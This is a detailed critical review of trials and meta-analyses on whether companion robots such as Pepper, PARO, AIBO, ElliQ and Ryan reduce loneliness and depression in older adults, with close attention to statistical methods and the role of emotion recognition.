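*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the robot Pepper among 33 residents of nine care homes, eight in England and one in Japan. Twenty-three residents had the robot in their rooms for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and 10 received usual care. Pepper talked, played music and games, and helped residents contact their families. Twelve residents had a version that started with knowledge of their culture, and 11 had a more limited version. Both versions learned residents' preferences from their answers. The researchers do not describe either version as estimating mood.

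On an eight-item loneliness scale that runs from 8 to 32, the average fell from 16.8 to 15.8 among residents with either robot and rose from 15.7 to 16.5 among those without. The difference between the groups' changes was about 0.37 standard deviations, slightly more than in Tokyo, but not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for this difference from roughly 2 points worse with a robot to 5 points better. The trial was too small to confirm or rule out a useful effect.

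The more favourable result was for emotional well-being, scored from 0 to 100. It rose from 78.8 to 82.4 with either robot and fell from 82.8 to 67.6 without one, a statistically significant difference. About four-fifths of that difference came from the decline in the group without a robot. The spread of scores in that group also more than doubled, which suggests that a few of its 10 residents got much worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents in this group may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. Emotional well-being was also the only one of 12 measures on which the groups differed significantly, and one such result would not be surprising even if the robots had no effect on any of them.

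### PARO and AIBO

The 7-point difference that Murayama and Takase used for planning came from a New Zealand trial by Hayley Robinson and three colleagues, published in 2013. They randomised 40 residents of a rest home and hospital in Auckland to hour-long group sessions with PARO, twice a week for 12 weeks, or to the home's normal activities. The difference in loneliness was about 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than in Tokyo. The control group also had something to do, so relief from boredom is less likely to explain the result. But the PARO sessions gave residents something new to talk about together, and those conversations may have helped as much as the robot.

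Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10, a difference in final scores is significant only if it is above about 6 points. If the true effect were 3 points, a trial of that size would usually find no significant difference, and any significant estimate would be at least twice the true value.

In 2008, Marian Banks and two colleagues compared a living dog with Sony's robot dog, AIBO. For eight weeks, 38 residents of American long-term care facilities received either weekly visits from one of the dogs or no visits. Both dogs reduced loneliness compared with no visits, with no significant difference between them. But with about 13 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation, so it does not show that AIBO was as good as the living dog. The visits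 also provided human company, because someone had to bring either dog.

Other PARO trials involved people with dementia or focused on depression. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2017 New Zealand trial in which 24 people spent six weeks with the seal at day centres and at home. That trial measured depression with a scale designed for people with dementia. The paper also includes a 2024 trial of weekly half-hour group sessions with 118 older people in Taiwan, which measured both loneliness and depression. Across the seven trials with depression results, the average benefit was small, at 0.25 standard deviations, and results varied little between trials. The pooled result for loneliness was not significant with or without the Taiwanese trial.

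An earlier Taiwanese study is easy to confuse with this trial. In *The Impact of a Paro Intervention on Depression and Well-Being*, Chen, Moyle and Jones (2019) observed care-home residents with depression for eight weeks, then gave each of them a PARO to keep day and night for another eight. Twenty people completed the study. The first eight weeks show how their scores changed without the seal, which is more informative than a single starting score, but the study had no separate comparison group.

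### Robotic pets for people with family carers

Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) describes a pilot trial in which Steven Albert and colleagues tested simpler robots with 50 pairs, each a person aged 60 or over and a carer. Twenty-four of the older people had dementia. Half received a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy of their choice for four weeks, and the other half received one at the end of the trial.

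Positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 in the group with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 in the group without one. Negative emotions declined slightly in both groups, with no difference between them. The pets may therefore have made people more cheerful without making them less sad. The trial did not report results for loneliness.

The 7.3-point difference in change probably overstates the effect. The group that received pets started 3 points lower, and regression to the mean would tend to narrow that gap even without pets. The groups ended 4.3 points apart. The carers also gave all the ratings and knew who had received a pet, so any who were pleased to see a person enjoying one could easily have overestimated how much that person's mood had improved.

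Albert and colleagues noticed that people showed the robotic pets to others and talked about them even when they rarely played with them. They suggest that the next study compare the robot with an ordinary stuffed animal. The stuffed animal would serve as an active control, which provides similar attention or activity without the component being tested. If both groups improved equally, the robot's purring and barking would not justify the extra cost.

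### PIO sessions and Alexa routines

*Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025) studied 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at two day-care centres in Daegu, South Korea. Half attended twelve 50-minute sessions with a robot called PIO over six weeks, and half received usual care. Cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points in the PIO group and 0.1 in the usual-care group. The trial is one of the seven in the pooled depression estimate.

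The PIO group had ten hours of organised activity that the control group did not. Mental exercises and the company of whoever led them could help people even without a robot. Lim and Oh's comparison can help a day centre decide whether to add the whole programme, but researchers would need to offer the same exercises without PIO to learn what the robot contributes.

In *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, Shade, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave an Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, to 50 people aged 60 and over who lived alone and had chronic pain. The speaker is not a robot, although Gou and colleagues list the trial as one of a "conversational robot". For 12 weeks, 24 participants used standard routines of meditation, games, music and jokes. The other 26 used routines that greeted them by name and matched their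 preferences and the location of their pain. People in the personalised group started a routine about 127 times on average, compared with 101 in the standard group.

Accounts of the effect on loneliness differ. USC's *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025) reports that both groups felt significantly less lonely and depressed. Zhang and Qin's *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) reports that depression fell in both groups, but loneliness fell significantly only with the personalised routines. Even if only one group's loneliness fell significantly, showing that personalisation helped would require a direct comparison of the two groups' changes in loneliness. One group's score could fall by 4 points and just reach significance while the other's fell by 3 and just missed it. Because everyone had a speaker, the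 trial also can't show how much having one helped.

### Was the Korean comparison of 60 people randomised?

Lee's more recent study, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (July 2026), measured these three outcomes in people who live alone, the group that Korean municipalities usually supply with robots. It compared 30 people who had a care robot for two months with 30 who did not. According to Zhang and Qin, all three outcomes changed significantly more favourably in the robot group. In interviews, participants credited the robot's company, a restored daily routine and greater self-confidence.

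There is no good evidence that Lee randomised these participants. Zhang and Qin write that participants "were allocated" to the two groups, which could describe random assignment or a choice by welfare staff. The study's title calls it a mixed-methods study, not a randomised trial. Without random assignment, staff might have given robots to the people who seemed keenest. The study is still better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it should not count as a randomised trial unless Lee documents how people entered each group.

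Several other Korean studies have similar limits. In *Tailored Intervention Program Using Humanoid AI Mini-Robot for Older Adults With Depression*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared eight depressed people in a rural area, who stretched and listened to music with a small robot every day for ten weeks, with ten who received routine remote support from a mental health centre. This is one of the few comparisons to recruit people because they were depressed, but 18 participants are too few for a reliable estimate. *Effects of a cognitive-based intervention program using social robot PIO* tested PIO with older people living alone and had a comparison group, but did not assign participants to groups at random. *The Effects of a Robot-Assisted Intervention Program on Cognitive Function* (2026), which tested an eight-week programme for older people living in the community, was also quasi-experimental.

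### The ElliQ trial has no posted results

Researchers have run one randomised trial of ElliQ. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a registry entry from Baycrest, a Canadian centre for older people, describes a trial for people aged 70 and over who live alone and use little technology. One group was to have ElliQ for eight weeks while the other waited, and then the groups would swap. The researchers planned to measure loneliness, mood and quality of life before and after each period, so they could also see whether any benefit lasted after the first group returned the robot.

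The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. In 2024 Elizabeth Broadbent still described a randomised trial as the next step for ElliQ, which suggests that the developers had no published trial to cite. Researchers may fail to publish because of staff changes, technical problems or too few participants, so the missing results are not necessarily unfavourable. However, the favourable ElliQ surveys warrant more caution without findings from a controlled trial.

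The trial was meant to enrol 100 people, half at Baycrest and half in San Francisco, but only 54 enrolled. If loneliness scores varied as much as they did in Tokyo, 100 people would have given the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.1 points, the difference found there. With 54 people, the true difference would have to be about 4.2 points for the same chance of detection. A non-significant result would therefore not show that ElliQ has no effect.

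At least one other home trial is planned. A listing on Tundra Space describes a six-week pilot of a robot called HUMANE for Chinese people aged 50 and over whose families care for them. The researchers will assign participants to two groups and measure loneliness and emotional state, but they mainly want to find out whether people can and will use the robot at home.

### How the results compare

The table shows the main randomised comparisons of a robot with no robot that have results for loneliness or mood.

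| Trial and robot | People, setting and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murayama and Takase, BOCCO emo | 73 people at home, 4 weeks | Nothing | Loneliness 0.28 SD lower; depression not clearly different |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, Pepper | 33 people in care homes, 2 weeks | Usual care | Loneliness 0.37 SD lower, not significant; emotional well-being better |
| Robinson and colleagues, PARO | 40 people in a rest home and hospital, 12 weeks | Normal activities | Loneliness 0.7 SD lower |
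| Banks and colleagues, AIBO | 38 people in long-term care, 8 weeks | No visits, or a living dog | Less loneliness than with no visits; no clear difference from the dog |
| Albert and colleagues, robotic pets | 50 people with carers, 4 weeks | Waiting list | More positive emotion; no difference in negative emotion |

Robinson's trial found the largest difference in loneliness, although its control group had the home's usual activities. The difference in the Tokyo trial was smaller, even though its control group received nothing. If attention explained the whole benefit, we would expect the opposite. But the trials also differ in robot, country, length and participants, so they can't show how much the choice of comparison matters. Banks's trial comes closest to testing the robot itself, because AIBO and the living dog were both brought on visits, but it was too small to show whether they worked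 equally well.

Residents of institutions may benefit more than people at home. Murayama and Takase suggest that frequent social contact in care facilities could amplify a robot's effect, and that Japanese participants may be less willing to express loneliness. The first explanation fits the PARO sessions, where residents shared the seal. In the Pepper trial, each resident used the robot alone, and the difference in loneliness was much closer to the difference in the Tokyo trial. Group sessions may therefore matter more than living in an institution, but the Pepper estimate is too uncertain to establish this.

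Length of use is another possible explanation. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reviewed nine studies, six of which found significant reductions in loneliness, and suggests that short or infrequent use may explain why the other three did not. Two weeks with Pepper may well be too short to relieve loneliness that has lasted for years. But much of a robot's appeal in the first month could be novelty. An agency that expects someone to keep a robot for two years can learn little from any of these trials about the second year.

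The evidence for loneliness looks stronger than the evidence for depression partly because researchers studied different people. The trials in Tokyo and Auckland used the UCLA loneliness scale, while several depression trials enrolled people with dementia and used other questionnaires. Murayama and Takase measured both outcomes in the same people and found differences of similar size. Few of the depression trials enrolled people because they had depression, and participants with few symptoms can improve only a little. The small average benefit for depressive symptoms is therefore weak evidence on whether a robot can treat depression.

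In these trials, only BOCCO emo's human operators are known to have judged how a user felt and adapted their replies. PARO, AIBO and the robotic pets respond to touch or sound without estimating mood, and the Pepper software adapted to culture and preferences. Gou and colleagues mention "emotion-related behaviors" in a Korean trial that used a humanoid robot for cognitive training with 135 people. This could mean the robot displayed emotions, recognised them or both. ElliQ now uses sentiment analysis, but its trial has no posted results, and the version tested may have worked differently. The robot that Kim and colleagues studied recognised emotion, but their study had no control group.

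## Why do pooled analyses disagree?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average, which is usually more precise than any single result. Two recent meta-analyses of companion robots reached different conclusions about loneliness. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, pooled 19 studies with 1,083 people and found that robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations. Gou and colleagues, who included only randomised trials, found a small benefit for depression and no significant effect on loneliness. But their average reduction in loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.67 standard deviations, so the two results differ less in size than in certainty.

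### How a meta-analysis weights studies

Researchers first convert every result into a standardised effect size. For loneliness, a minus sign means that people with a robot were less lonely. Each study then gets the weight

w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

where SE is the study's standard error, which shrinks as the number of participants grows, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects from one study to the next. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. A seal that care-home residents share in a group may help more than a talking robot that someone uses alone, so the studies are not all estimating the same number. A related figure, I², gives the share of the differences between results that chance can't explain.

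When results vary widely between studies, pooling weights the studies more equally, so a small, unusual one can have nearly as much influence as a large one. Each study's weight is 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ² is the variance in true effects between studies. For a trial with N people in two equal groups, SE² is roughly 4/N. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash included a Taiwanese PARO trial with 118 people and a Turkish trial of a robotic cat with 36. If true effects did not vary, the weights would be 29.5 and 9, and the PARO trial would count more than three times as much. But they estimated τ² at 1.008 for their controlled studies, which makes the weights about 0.96 and 0.89.

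An average can also hide how much the effect varies. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) therefore reports a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. For all 19 studies in the 2025 analysis, the confidence interval for the average runs from -0.92 to -0.26, but the published between-study variance (τ²) of 0.236 implies a prediction interval of about -1.7 to 0.5. A new programme could therefore reduce loneliness much more than the average, leave it unchanged, or moderately increase it.

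### Why three trials give such a wide interval

Gou and colleagues had only three trials with loneliness results. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from -2.57 to 1.23, which includes both a very large benefit and serious harm. Much of this width comes from the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which allows for the difficulty of estimating heterogeneity from a few studies. It multiplies the standard error by a value from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of trials, instead of the usual 1.96. With three trials, that value is 4.30.

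Half the width of the interval is 1.90, so the standard error is

1.90 / 4.30 = 0.44

The table shows what the interval would be if the average and standard error stayed the same but the multiplier changed.

| Trials in the pool | Multiplier | 95 percent interval around -0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | -6.28 to 4.94 |
| 3 | 4.30 | -2.57 to 1.23 |
| 7 | 2.45 | -1.75 to 0.41 |
| 19 | 2.10 | -1.60 to 0.26 |
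| Any number, without the adjustment | 1.96 | -1.54 to 0.20 |

Even with the usual multiplier, the interval would include zero, so the adjustment is not the only reason the result is non-significant. The three trials' results also differed widely, with an I² of 89 percent. If they had differed only by chance, the standard error with 190 participants would have been about 0.15, a third of the actual figure.

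Gou and colleagues left out each trial in turn to check whether any one of them explained the non-significant result. The result stayed non-significant each time, so they concluded that none did. But leaving out one trial leaves only two, which raises the multiplier for the confidence interval to 12.71, so almost any pair would have given a non-significant result. They also suggested that loneliness may respond less to short digital programmes because so much of it is caused by bereavement and shrinking social networks. That may be true, but the confidence interval is too wide to support it.

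When trthe results of trials differ, the pooled result can be non-significant even if every trial found a significant effect. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) combined Robinson's PARO trial with Banks's trial of the robot dog AIBO. Each had found a significant reduction in loneliness, but the pooled effect was not significant (-0.51, with an interval from -1.24 to 0.22).

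Neither of those trials is in the 2026 loneliness pool. The seal in Robinson's trial would have qualified, since Gou and colleagues accepted three other PARO trials. Their listed search terms include "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "conversational agent" but not "robot", so the search could easily have missed older studies of robotic animals. The Tokyo trial by Murayama and Takase is in neither the 2025 nor the 2026 pool. It appeared after Mehrabi and Ghezelbash had finished searching, and Gou's team may have missed it, or excluded it because human operators wrote the replies.

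One of the three trials that Gou and colleagues included, the Alexa trial, had no group without a speaker. Combining it with trials of PARO and Pepper gives an average that doesn't answer a clear question.

### Why controlled studies looked better than uncontrolled ones

In the 2025 analysis, the 8 studies with a control group had an average effect of -0.88, and the 11 without one averaged -0.40. We would normally expect a smaller effect in the controlled studies, because a comparison group lets researchers subtract improvements that would have happened anyway. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that rigorous methods capture the true effect better. But a control group doesn't make a robot work better, and the two sets of studies also differ in their robots, settings and participants.

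The gap could also be due to chance. The two averages have standard errors of 0.349 and 0.096, so the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.349² + 0.096²) = 0.36

The gap of 0.48 is about 1.3 times its standard error, and it would need to be about twice the standard error to be statistically significant.

The printed interval for the controlled studies, -1.71 to 0.042, contains a mistake. It includes zero, but the p-value of 0.042 means it should not. Because such an interval extends equally far on either side of the average, the upper limit should be about -0.042, allowing for rounding, so the minus sign was probably left out. The corrected interval is compatible with a very large effect or almost none.

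The Turkish trial explains part of the high average. For two months, 18 dialysis patients spent 20 minutes a week with a robotic cat during treatment, and their loneliness fell far more than that of 18 patients without one. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash estimate that the effect was 1.9 standard deviations larger than in studies of people in their own homes. The trial is one of the 8 controlled studies and supplies 4 of their 20 effect sizes, so it probably had between an eighth and a fifth of the weight in the average. If its effect was about -2, the other seven studies would average between -0.72 and -0.60, which is closer to the average of -0.40 in uncontrolled studies but still a larger reduction.

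The same 36 people are also the only evidence for two of the paper's broader findings. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report that robots work better in Turkey than in the United States, perhaps because of communal caregiving norms, and better in hospitals than at home. The Turkish trial is their only study from Turkey and their only hospital study. Its participants probably didn't live in the hospital, since dialysis patients generally go there only for treatment and a third group in the trial kept pet fish at home. The finding for Japan comes from six nursing-home residents who had an AIBO.

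For the Pepper trial, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash seem to have compared one robot with another. Their paper lists 12 people with a robot and 11 controls, but only 10 residents had usual care, while 11 had the more limited robot. The caption to their chart of results also lists a time point before the intervention. If they counted differences between groups before anyone had a robot, those results would have pulled the average towards zero.

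The total of 1,083 participants also makes the evidence seem stronger than it is, because only 201 of them were in a control group. A few people may have been counted twice. Two four-week American studies of voice assistants, by overlapping research teams, had 16 and 15 participants with the same average age of 85.2. Kim and Jeon checked for double counting in their own review and found, for example, four papers about one group of 415 Australians. They let each group contribute only once to any average.

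### Results that may be missing

Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which is called publication bias. Researchers look for it with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its standard error. Without this bias, small studies should scatter widely and evenly on both sides of the average, and large ones should lie close to it. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found moderate asymmetry, with too few small studies on the unfavourable side, and acknowledge that they may have overestimated the benefit.

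But they also argue that robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier, so a lack of studies showing large increases may be natural. This doesn't deal with the main problem, because the funnel is centred on the average of -0.59, not on zero. The missing studies could therefore have found a small benefit or none. Also, even if a robot never makes people lonelier, a small trial can appear to show that it does, because the people who receive it may happen to have a bad month.

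As an example with invented figures, suppose a robot's true effect is -0.3 and many teams each test it on 20 people, with 20 controls. Each team's estimate has a standard error of about 0.32.

- About 17 percent of the trials will find more loneliness in the robot group, purely by chance.
- Only about 16 percent will find a significant reduction.
- If journals publish only those significant trials, their average will be about -0.8, more than twice the true effect.

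Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also report a significant Egger's test, a statistical check for asymmetry, but their version is hard to interpret. Their regression of effect size on precision (1/SE) gave an intercept of -0.825, which is the predicted effect in a study with no precision. If robots had the same effect everywhere and every result had been published, the intercept would equal that effect, not zero. The slope would show whether less precise studies found larger effects, but they don't report it. The asymmetry in the plot is therefore better evidence than the test, though Kim and Jeon point out that asymmetry can have other causes, such as real differences between small and large studies.

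Pooled analyses can leave out even published results. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash read 93 papers in full and excluded 74, often because the papers lacked the numbers needed to calculate an effect and emails to the researchers didn't produce them. A paper that reports only "no significant difference" is especially likely to be excluded for this reason. None of these averages could include the completed ElliQ trial, because it has no posted results.

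### What counts as AI in the depression results

Gou and colleagues' title refers to "AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents", and they excluded purely rule-based systems that could not adapt. Yet three of their eight trials tested PARO, which can't converse. The largest trial, with 142 healthy older people in Spain, tested a computerised programme of memory and thinking exercises. It involved no robot, and its only listed AI component was an "interactive digital cognitive training system with structured task progression".

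These choices matter because the benefit for depression came mainly from cognitive training. Cognitive training programmes had an average effect of -0.40, compared with -0.07 for programmes meant to provide company. The interval for companionship runs from -0.47 to 0.33, so its effect could be as large as that of cognitive training. Still, the overall figure of -0.25 is poor evidence that a robot relieves depression by keeping someone company.

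Kim and Jeon also pooled seven randomised trials with depression results, apparently none of them among Gou's seven. Their average, -0.20, was almost the same as Gou's but not significant. Because they reviewed robots for patients of any age, two of their trials used questionnaires designed for children. The similar averages may therefore be a coincidence.

In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) reviewed robots, voice assistants and chatbots for older people without cognitive impairment and found a larger improvement in depression. They had planned to compare treated and untreated groups but found too few suitable studies, so they pooled each treated group's change from before to after treatment.

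| Analysis | What it pooled | Effect on depression (minus = fewer symptoms) |
|---|---|---|
| Satake and colleagues | Before-and-after changes in 9 studies | -0.46 (-0.60 to -0.33) |
| Gou and colleagues | 7 randomised trials | -0.25 (-0.48 to -0.02) |
| Gou and colleagues, cognitive training | Some of the same 7 | -0.40 (-0.62 to -0.19) |
| Gou and colleagues, companionship | Some of the same 7 | -0.07 (-0.47 to 0.33) |
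| Kim and Jeon | 7 randomised trials, including children | -0.20 (-0.49 to 0.08) |

The before-and-after figure is about twice as large as the overall figures from randomised trials. We would expect this if around half of the improvement would have happened without the technology, although the analyses also cover different people and devices. Satake's team warns that regression to the mean could have affected its averages. The typical change on the 15-point GDS was 1.3 points, which the researchers call modest.

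### Do robotic pets work better than talking robots?

*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 randomised trials of digital help for loneliness and classed four of them as trials of robots. Robotic pets had a large effect, at -1.17 (-2.24 to -0.11), but conversational robots had almost none, at -0.08 (-0.64 to 0.48).

Each of these averages comes from only two trials, although the team's rule was to pool at least three. The pet trials are the Taiwanese PARO study and the Turkish cat study again. One of the "conversational robots" is Pepper, and the other is Fido, a therapy chatbot with no body, which researchers tested on Polish adults with an average age of 27. Fido's comparison group received a self-help book, whereas the comparison groups in the pet trials received nothing in place of the robot. Comparing the two averages therefore gives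 little indication of whether an older person should have a furry robot or a talking one.

Hansen's team did not use the Hartung-Knapp adjustment. With the same standard error and the adjustment's multiplier for two trials, the interval for pets would run from about -8 to 6. No treatment could plausibly have an effect that large in either direction, so the adjustment is of little practical use with two trials. But the significant finding for pets depends on the usual method's assumption that the estimate of heterogeneity is reliable, which it can't be with only two results.

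Other analyses had different results. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between robotic pets and voice assistants, but the interval extended a full standard deviation in each direction, so a large difference is possible. They also classed the emotion-recognising robot that Kim and colleagues studied as a voice assistant, and did not compare robots with and without emotion recognition. Satake and colleagues found a larger improvement in loneliness with talking robots (0.48) than with speakers and chatbots (0.27), but only four studies used robots and the intervals overlap.

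### Do the averages apply to people living at home?

The most favourable results come from institutions. In 2024, Yen and colleagues pooled eight randomised trials in long-term care facilities and found large reductions in loneliness and depression. Group activities reduced depression more than individual ones, and longer programmes more than shorter ones. But Hansen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of four nursing-home trials that found no significant effect on loneliness. Gou's team found no significant effect on depression in institutions (-0.17, from -0.51 to 0.18). Even within institutions, the conclusion seems to depend on which trials the researchers include.

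The controlled evidence on loneliness includes hardly any older people who live alone at home. Of the eight controlled studies in the 2025 analysis, only the non-randomised study of PIO involved people living in their own homes. An agency that places robots in private homes therefore can't assume that -0.88, or even -0.59, applies to its clients.

*Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) covers 79 studies conducted outside care homes. The studies tested all kinds of help, from choirs to robots, and the researchers judged them too different to average. Community activities such as group meetings tended to do better than technology. The researchers rated all 24 randomised trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants scored their own loneliness while knowing which help they had received.

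Using the same rating tool, Gou and colleagues judged most of their trials to be at low risk, although participants in those trials could also see whether they had a robot. Kim and Jeon rated none of their 34 trials as low risk. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash used a different checklist and removed its questions about blinding because nobody can hide a robot from its user. The researchers can't fairly be blamed for this, but participants' expectations can still influence their answers. For someone living alone at home, the Tokyo trial's estimate of 0.28 standard deviations is a better guide than any of the pooled averages, even though it comes from one small trial in which human operators wrote the replies.

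## Does recognising emotion add to a robot's effect?

PARO and AIBO reduced loneliness in trials without recognising emotion, so a robot that does recognise it may help even if the recognition contributes nothing. A buyer needs to know whether the same robot would help less if its software stopped recognising the user's mood. Comparing a robot with no robot can't show this, because people with the robot also get its conversation, reminders and novelty. Researchers need a component trial, which compares the same robot with and without one feature, in this case emotion recognition.

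No known published trial has compared a robot with and without emotion recognition in lonely older people and measured their loneliness. The closest is a study of ten people who used two versions of the companion robot Ryan.

### Ryan with its emotional functions on and off

Abdollahi and colleagues recruited residents of an independent-living facility in Lakewood, Colorado. The residents were 77 on average and had signs of both depression and early dementia. Each talked to Ryan for about 15 minutes twice a week for three weeks. Five residents, chosen at random, had the emotional functions off for three sessions and then on for three, while the other five had them on first. This crossover design let the researchers compare each resident's results with and without the emotional functions.

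With the functions on, Ryan used the mood score to guide some of its replies and its facial expressions, including its smile. With them off, Ryan followed a script regardless of mood and made no facial expressions.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Words per answer | 4.11 with emotional functions on, 3.71 with them off (p = 0.001) |
| Facial valence, as scored by the software | No significant difference (p = 0.446) |
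| Sentiment of the user's words | No significant difference (p = 0.958) |
| Self-rated mood, 0 to 10 | Median rose from 7 before a session to 9 after it, across both versions |
| GDS and PHQ-9 | Measured only before and after the whole study |

The only statistically significant difference between the versions is small, at 0.4 of a word, or about 0.09 standard deviations. Its p-value also overstates the certainty, because the statistical model treated more than 12,000 answers from only ten people as nearly independent. If the emotional version suited some residents and not others, ten people are too few to show how it would affect other residents.

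The number of answers is oddly high, at about 200 a session over 60 sessions, or one every four or five seconds. Ryan's speech recognition may have split many answers at pauses, in which case words per answer would partly reflect how often people paused. Longer answers also don't necessarily mean that people felt understood, because some of Ryan's emotional replies ended in a follow-up question, which invites more words than a plain statement.

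The software labelled more expressions as positive when the emotional functions were on: 30 percent against 26 in one group, and 45 against 33 in the other. Abdollahi and colleagues read this as a better reaction to the emotional version, but the difference in valence was not significant in their own statistical model. Even a real difference could arise simply because people tend to smile back at a smiling face.

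The depression scores can't be used to compare the two versions, because everyone had used both by the time of the second questionnaire. The average score on the 30-question GDS fell by 1.9 points, but most of that fall came from one 80-year-old woman, whose score went from 18 to 2. Without her, the average fall was 0.3.

Besides reporting an "emotion on" session for one resident that conflicts with the schedule, the paper lists a woman in the group that started with the emotional functions off but describes her as starting with them on. If the analysis used the wrong labels for either resident, it could have made a real difference between the versions harder to detect.

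A more basic problem is that the "on" version changed both the replies and the face. Several residents singled out the smile. One enjoyed Ryan when it smiled and found it "kind of crummy" when it didn't, and a staff member said participants kept talking to her about the smiling. In an experiment with older adults, Yueh and colleagues (2026) found that a robot's positive facial expressions increased rapport and trust. A robot can smile at everyone without a camera, so the Ryan study would need a third version that smiled but didn't use the mood score to show what recognition added.

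Nobody told the residents there were two versions, but most noticed the change. They filled in the exit survey after using both, so it is unclear which version led to their high ratings for Ryan's empathy (4.57 out of 5 on one question). Four of the paper's five authors list an affiliation with DreamFace Technologies, which makes Ryan and received the public grant that paid for the research.

### Do people notice emotional replies?

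People generally rate a robot as more empathic when it responds to their emotions, at least in experiments with younger adults. Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, randomly assigned 42 university students to one of two conversations about sleep and caffeine with NAO, a small humanoid robot. For 27 students, software estimated the emotion in their words and NAO spoke a version of its next line that matched it. The other 15 heard neutral lines. Students in the emotional group rated the robot as more empathic and as having more of a mind, but they did not talk more emotionally or reveal more about themselves, and the robot did not persuade them any better.

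That last result matters for Ryan, because one way recognising emotion could reduce loneliness is by encouraging people to open up to a robot that seems to understand them. The students showed no sign of this after 15 to 20 minutes. Lonely older people might react differently over months, but a robot with good empathy ratings may not change how its users talk or feel.

Churamani, Axelsson and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning for Affective Robotics*, compared three versions of the robot Pepper as a well-being coach for 20 people with an average age of 27. Five people had a version with a fixed script, nine had one that responded to their facial expressions, and six had one that also learned each person's expressions as it went along. Participants rated both responsive versions as better at understanding how they felt. But after a cheerful answer, those versions also said they were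 happy for the person and made a gesture, while the scripted version went straight to the next question. Participants may have been rating this extra kindness rather than how accurately Pepper read their expressions. The researchers had also excluded anyone with high anxiety or depression.

An earlier experiment with Ryan suggests that recognition accuracy matters little for these ratings. In *Studying Effects of Incorporating Automated Affect Perception with Spoken Dialog* (Mollahosseini, Abdollahi and Mahoor, 2018), people watched videos and then talked to Ryan about them. A low-accuracy facial expression recogniser guided Ryan's replies in one version, and a human observer guided them in another. Participants rated the first version as highly as the second, and rated both as more empathic and likeable than a version that ignored their expressions.

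This may mean that even rough recognition is enough, because the robot gets the important moments right, or that recognition does nothing and people simply like a robot that comments on feelings. The experiment did not include a robot that made the same comments at random, which might have scored just as well.

The results for Pepper's personalised version hint in the other direction. It followed the same responsive script as the unpersonalised version but read faces differently, and people rated it as nicer and more pleasant. This is weak evidence, because the study compared six people with nine on dozens of ratings. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a later paper from the same group, lists four lessons, including that gains in recognition accuracy are "unimportant" and that recognition alone is insufficient for adaptation. Advertising a more accurate recogniser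 therefore does not show that users will benefit from it.

People may also like adaptive robots partly because the conversation is freer. In *VITA* (2023), another study of a robot coach, people felt more negative and tense with a scripted version than with either a generic version or one that kept learning during the coaching.

### Other ways a robot could reduce loneliness

Emotion recognition is supposed to help by making people feel understood, and experiments with chatbots link that feeling to reduced loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a chatbot companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and that feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's general performance. The participants were adults recruited online, not older people in particular. The chatbots worked from text,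 so people felt heard without a camera or microphone detecting their mood.

Knowing that the listener is a machine, as a robot's user always does, may weaken the effect. Yidan Yin and two colleagues reported in 2024 that people felt more heard by replies an AI had written than by replies from humans, but less heard once they knew that a reply came from AI. Those participants were not specifically older people either.

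A robot's company may help people even if they don't feel understood. Satake and colleagues say it is unclear which features of a talking device create a sense of companionship, but suggest that a physical body and people's tendency to treat devices as persons may contribute. They cite a study of a voice assistant in which lonelier participants were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and these greetings predicted a later fall in loneliness. Regression to the mean could explain part of that link, since lonelier people have more room to improve. People do respond socially to robots from the start. When Yamamoto and colleagues filmed older adults, software detected a happy expression at the beginning of the conversation in 21 of the 35 with a robot and 22 with a person, although these early smiles may just be politeness.

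Who starts the conversation could matter too. Ring, in *Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults*, reports a pilot in which fourteen older people had an animated conversational agent at home for a week. The agent either spoke first or waited for the user, and it reduced loneliness more when it spoke first. An inexpensive motion sensor triggered those conversations, so it may have provided the benefit that makers hope to get from emotion recognition. The pilot was far too small and short to settle this.

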